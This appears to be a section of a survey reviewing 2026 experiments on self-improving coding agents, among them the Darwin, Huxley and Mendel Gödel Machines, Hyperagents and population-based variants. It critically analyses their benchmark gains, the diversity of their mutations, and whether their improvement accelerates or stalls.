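A language model can in principle turn any program into any other, which would give it an enormous set of possible moves. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested how many of these moves models use. They had a model modify a small program for steering an agent around a grid, then keep modifying each result for 300 steps. They accepted every valid change, so any tendency to return to the same programs came from the model and not from selection. They also recorded each program's structure, which includes loops and conditions but not details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

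The main experiment used one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs. In 87% of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures in 300 steps, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains led back to a structure it had already used. Some chains eventually alternated between two programs. Classical mutation, which replaces a random branch of the program with a new random one, produced about 143 different structures per chain. It also returned to a known structure in about half its steps, but it kept finding new ones.

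Convergence is common but avoidable, and it depends heavily on the wording of the instruction as well as on the model. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", the model produced an average of 140 structures over 30 chains, about as many as classical mutation. When they asked for a small mutation, it produced an average of 1.7. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one structure in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 225. These comparisons between models rest on a single chain for each model and instruction.

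A search that relies on neutral drift gains nothing by going back and forth between two designs, since the neighbouring designs are the same each time. Self-improving agents differ from this experiment because they see new test results at each step, which may lead them to new ideas. They also write in ordinary programming languages, which allow far more possible structures. Still, a thousand edits proposed by one model may contain only a handful of different ideas.

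### An archive of earlier agents

Some agents, such as *Live-SWE-agent* (described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026), rewrite their tools only while they work on a task. The systems in the rest of this section make changes that later versions inherit, so they move from one design to another. They all keep the language model's weights frozen and change only the scaffold.

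The best-known self-improving AI system is the Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests changes instead of proving that they help. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, has the parent edit its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

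Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages. Premise S2 is false for this system because it keeps worse designs and a single edit can change many parts of the program.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of archive in a later system. To test what the archive contributes, they ran the system with and without it on two tasks, five times each. The tasks were predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot.

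| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Without the archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| With a fixed improvement procedure | 0.00 | 0.21 |

(The figures are median scores on tasks the agents had not trained on. The last row belongs to a later part of this section.)

The archive matters, but this test doesn't compare it with the strict climber of S2. In the version without an archive, each new agent replaced the previous one even if it was worse, whereas a strict climber would have kept the better of the two. The result shows that a searcher has to keep its good designs, but not whether it also needs the mediocre ones as stepping stones. Testing that would require comparing the archive with a system that always edits its best agent so far.

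The zeros also exaggerate the gains in paper review. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so its score didn't measure how well the model could judge papers. If half the papers had been accepted, random guesses in the right format would have scored 0.5. Much of the improvement from 0 to 0.71 may therefore have come from a single fix to the format, followed by much smaller gains.

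### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that scores well now may produce descendants that score poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents based on the combined successes and failures of each agent and all its descendants, a form of selection for evolvability.

Suppose agent A has solved 14 of 20 tasks and its descendants 28 of 80, while agent B has solved 10 of 20 and its descendants 50 of 80. A is the better agent, but its lineage, counting A itself, has a success rate of 42%, compared with 60% for B's, so the system is more likely to choose B as a parent. To choose, the system draws a random number for each lineage from a probability distribution centred near that lineage's success rate, then picks the lineage with the highest number. The distribution is wider for lineages with few tests, so they sometimes win the draw and get tested further.

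The system must also divide its effort between testing agents and creating new ones. It creates one only when the number of tests so far, raised to some power below 1, is at least the number of agents. With a power of 0.6, for example, 200 tests allow 24 agents, or about eight tests per agent. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, an estimate from eight tests has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Pooling the results of five such agents reduces this to about 7 points. The lineage score may therefore help partly because it is less noisy, apart from anything it indicates about evolvability.

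*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system using this method could do as well as the theoretical Gödel machine if it knew the true long-run value of each lineage. In practice, the system can only estimate that value from the descendants produced so far, so it can't recognize a lineage whose best descendants are still many edits away.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

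The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents well but learns little from its archive about what to change, because each edit responds to one agent's failure on one task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, added two kinds of edit based on comparing attempts. In the first, an agent looks for a weakness shared by its attempts at two different tasks. In the second, an agent that failed a task studies how an agent from another lineage handled it and adapts what worked to its own code.

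The argument for these edits uses an artificial landscape. A design has 100 parts, and each part has one right state. Each of 200 tasks depends on five of the parts, and an agent solves it only if all five are right. If *d* parts are wrong, the chance of solving a random task is

((100 − *d*) / 100)^5

| Wrong parts | Chance of solving a task | Gain from one repair (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
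| 80 | 0.03% | 0.01 |
| 40 | 7.8% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 33% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 59% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 95% | 4.9 |

Each repair adds more to the score than the one before, because the other parts a task needs are more likely to be right already. If an agent made repairs at a steady rate, its score would therefore rise faster and faster, even if the agent got no better at finding repairs.

The model leaves out the interactions that are central to the NK model. Each part's right state doesn't depend on the other parts, so a repair can never make an agent fail a task it used to solve. Some repairs bring no gain until other parts are right too, which creates plateaus, but no necessary change lowers the score, so the landscape has no valleys. The model can show how quickly different searchers climb such a landscape, but not whether real scaffolds have lower peaks where a search can get stuck. Liu and colleagues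 acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the full complexity of an editable scaffold.

Comparing failed tasks helps on this landscape because it narrows down which part is faulty. After one failure, any of the task's five parts could be at fault. If two failed tasks share a faulty part, the agent can limit its search to the parts that both tasks use. They share about 1.16 parts on average, so the agent is about four times as likely to pick the faulty one as it would be after a single failure.

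However, two failures often have different causes. With 20 wrong parts, two randomly chosen failed tasks share a wrong part only about 11% of the time. The simulation assumes that edits based on comparisons succeed up to twice as often as others, and does not test how often a comparison would be useful. The new system gets closer to the ideal design than its predecessor on the same budget under that assumption, but does only about as well without it. Real agents may have faults that affect many tasks at once, such as not reading the test files before writing code, and comparisons would then be much more useful.

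Liu and colleagues tested this on real agents with equal budgets. The Huxley and Mendel systems started from the same agent, built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each ran 200 tests and made 24 self-edits. The table shows the final scores on subsets of 60 tasks.

| System | Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 68.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 78.3% |
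| Mendel, without comparing tasks | 79.7% | – |
| Mendel, without comparing lineages | 74.6% | – |

The best Mendel agent also solved 210 of the 225 exercises in the full Polyglot benchmark, or 93.3%, so its high score was not limited to the subset. How much of its lead comes from the method is less clear, because Liu and colleagues could afford few repeated runs. The version without comparisons between lineages still has one more kind of edit than the Huxley system, based on comparing tasks, but it solved about two fewer tasks than that system. Either the extra kind of edit doesn't help by itself, or chance can shift a result by at least that much.

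Luck can affect which agent the system picks at the end. In the version without comparisons between lineages, the chosen agent had solved 14 of the 16 tasks it tried, or 88%, but solved only 74.6% of the whole subset. The top score after a few tests usually reflects luck as well as ability. Another run of the Huxley system might therefore have found or chosen a better agent, though a 15-point gap would be large for chance alone.

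The improvements also carried over to other tasks and models. The agent that the Mendel system evolved on Polyglot scored 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley agent. The same scaffold solved 96.9% of Polyglot when it ran on a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In one example, an agent had learned to treat an exercise's tests as an exact specification of function names, values and error messages. An agent from another lineage kept failing the same exercise. It compared its attempt with a successful one, and its edited successor solved the exercise. This resembles partition crossover, in which a searcher takes the better version of each group of parts from two parents, but the failing agent rewrites its own code to achieve the same behaviour instead of copying the other agent's files, which might not fit.

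Most of the Mendel system's edits involved reading tests and checking code against them, while the Huxley system's edits were more varied. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the Mendel edits are more general, and the results on other benchmarks support this interpretation. But the edits may also resemble each other because language models tend to return to the same few ideas, as they did in the experiment with mutation chains. This repetition would do little harm while those ideas still lead to improvements, but it could hold the search back once they no longer do.

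### Sharing discoveries across a population

In a branching archive, two useful discoveries can end up in different lineages and never be combined. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by selecting two parents at a time and letting each learn from the other's edits, successes and failures. Selection favours agents with high scores and, to a lesser extent, agents that solve different tasks from the rest. The system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models and about the same number of agents.

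Weng and colleagues traced nine new tools that accounted for much of the progress on SWE-bench. The best agent in their system had eight of these tools, compared with five for the best agent in the comparison system. Other agents in the comparison system had discovered the remaining four, but in separate branches. This fits the idea that useful discoveries are wasted when branches are isolated from each other.

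The moves in this system were also large. The Polyglot agent reached its final score in four rounds of editing, which added 8,677 lines of code, an average of more than 2,000 per round. The number of lines doesn't show how many parts of the design changed meaningfully, but edits this large are hard to describe as the single small changes that S2 assumes.

Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced Population-Centered Evolution in *The View from Nowhere*. Before each edit, a language model compares how the agents tested so far handled the same task, and reports how often each outcome occurred and what might explain it. Over three runs on Polyglot, the best agents solved an average of 99.4% of the 60 tasks used for the search, compared with 85.6% for Group-Evolving Agents with the same models. On SWE-bench, the figures over two runs were 75% and 70%. The new system also used less than half as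 many tokens on Polyglot, mainly because its agents finished their tasks in fewer steps.

The benefit came from information about the population as a whole, rather than from giving the editing process more to read. When Yan and colleagues gave it a separate summary of each agent's attempt, with no comparison between them, it did no better than when it saw only the parents. A bare count of outcomes across the population brought nearly the full benefit. Such a count shows whether a failure is specific to one agent or shared by most of them.

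Yan and colleagues began from the observation that a population of agents together solves more tasks than its best agent does alone. In the main Polyglot run of Group-Evolving Agents, the population solved all 60 tasks and the best agent solved 54. They attribute this gap to useful skills scattered among the agents, but much of it may come from luck, since a population of 20 gets 20 chances at each task. When they tested the best agent five more times, it solved every task at least once.

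### Editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people analyses past failures and generates instructions for improving the agent. The system can get better at carrying out these instructions but not at producing them. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction. Each agent contains the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes, and can edit both.

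This made little difference on Polyglot, where the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, so a fixed improvement procedure limits it less. In paper review and robot training, where the two skills differ, a version with a fixed procedure did much worse than the full system, as the earlier table shows. The agents developed tools for tracking performance across generations and kept notes for their successors, such as a warning that an edit had overcorrected and made the agent accept 94% of papers.

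Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvement procedure had become better in general. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, and gave them 50 iterations to improve at grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The improvement procedure could not change during this test. The score stayed at 0 with the original procedure and the original task-solving code. It rose to 0.62 with an evolved procedure and the original task-solving code, but to only 0.10 with the evolved task-solving code and the original procedure.

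This is the most direct evidence so far for premise A1, that gains make a system better at finding further gains. It also counts against S4, since the new procedure found improvements where the old one had found none. But the starting scores were zero partly because of the answer format, so much of the difference could reflect a better ability to notice and fix that problem.

The advantage nearly disappeared in longer runs. When the procedure could keep changing for 200 iterations, agents that started with an evolved procedure reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant. The better searcher reached about the same height sooner, as S4 would predict. But the frozen language model may have limited both, since a human-designed grader for the task scored only 0.67.

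### Whether the gains sped up, slowed or stopped

The table compares the systems on Polyglot. Some results cover the full benchmark and others cover subsets of about 60 tasks, so only large differences are meaningful.

| System | Language model | Start | Best | Length of run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 80 iterations |
| Hyperagents | same settings | 8.4% | 26.7% | 80 iterations |
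| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 38.2% | 88.3% | 20 iterations |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8% | 77.9% | 24 self-edits |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8% | 93.2% | 24 self-edits |
| Population-Centered Evolution | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 96.7% | 10 generations |

Weng and colleagues report that Group-Evolving Agents improved faster in the middle and late stages, and suggest that the archive had by then collected enough ideas to combine. However, they switched to a stronger language model after 10 of 20 iterations on Polyglot and 20 of 30 on SWE-bench. The comparison system got the same upgrade, so comparing the two systems is still valid. But the late speed-up doesn't show that self-improvement accelerated, because a better model would raise the scores of any scaffold.

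In a longer run by Yan and colleagues with a single language model, Group-Evolving Agents last improved in generation 13 of 20, reaching 91.7%. Population-Centered Evolution solved all 60 tasks by generation 2, so its score could not improve in the remaining 18. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also reports that SICA, an earlier agent that edits its whole codebase, reached "saturation". Zhang and colleagues state that their Hyperagents results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The Huxley and Mendel runs are too short to show a trend.

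None of these cases clearly shows a stall on a local peak. On a benchmark with a maximum score, every successful system's gains must eventually shrink. An agent that halves its failures with each improvement goes from 50% to 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.75%. A perfect score on 60 tasks is also an imprecise measure of an agent's ability. An agent that solves each task with a probability of 96% has about a 9% chance of solving all 60, and the chance that at least one of 20 such agents does so is 84%. Population-Centered Evolution's best agent averaged 96% when Yan and colleagues retested it.

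The runs are also too short to test premise S3. On a fully random landscape with 96 parts, an uphill walk makes about five improvements before it stops. If 24 designs were drawn at random from that landscape, about three of them after the first would beat every earlier design. A run with four or five improvements could therefore occur even on the most rugged landscape. Cost is one reason the runs are short. Weng and colleagues estimate that each run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000, almost all of it for testing.

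The frozen language model limits what we can infer when scores level off. The scaffold may be on a local peak, or it may already be getting nearly all it can out of the model. In the SWE-bench runs by Yan and colleagues, about 15% of the search tasks were not solved by any agent in the population. An agent with a better scaffold might solve them, or they may be too hard for the model.

The quality of the edits also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialized for programming but weaker at general reasoning. The Mendel system improved the agent only from 33.3% to 41.7%, removing about an eighth of its failures, compared with almost a third with the original model. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to poorer diagnosis, since an agent has to work out why it failed before it can write a useful edit.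 None of these systems can train a better model, but one that could might improve its diagnoses from one generation to the next.

Changing the model has so far brought larger gains than some self-improvement runs. The simple starting agent in the experiments by Yan and colleagues solved 65.1% of Polyglot with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, more than twice as many tasks as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved with o3-mini after 80 iterations. This fits Toby Ord's expectation that a system changing only its scaffold will soon run out of improvements.
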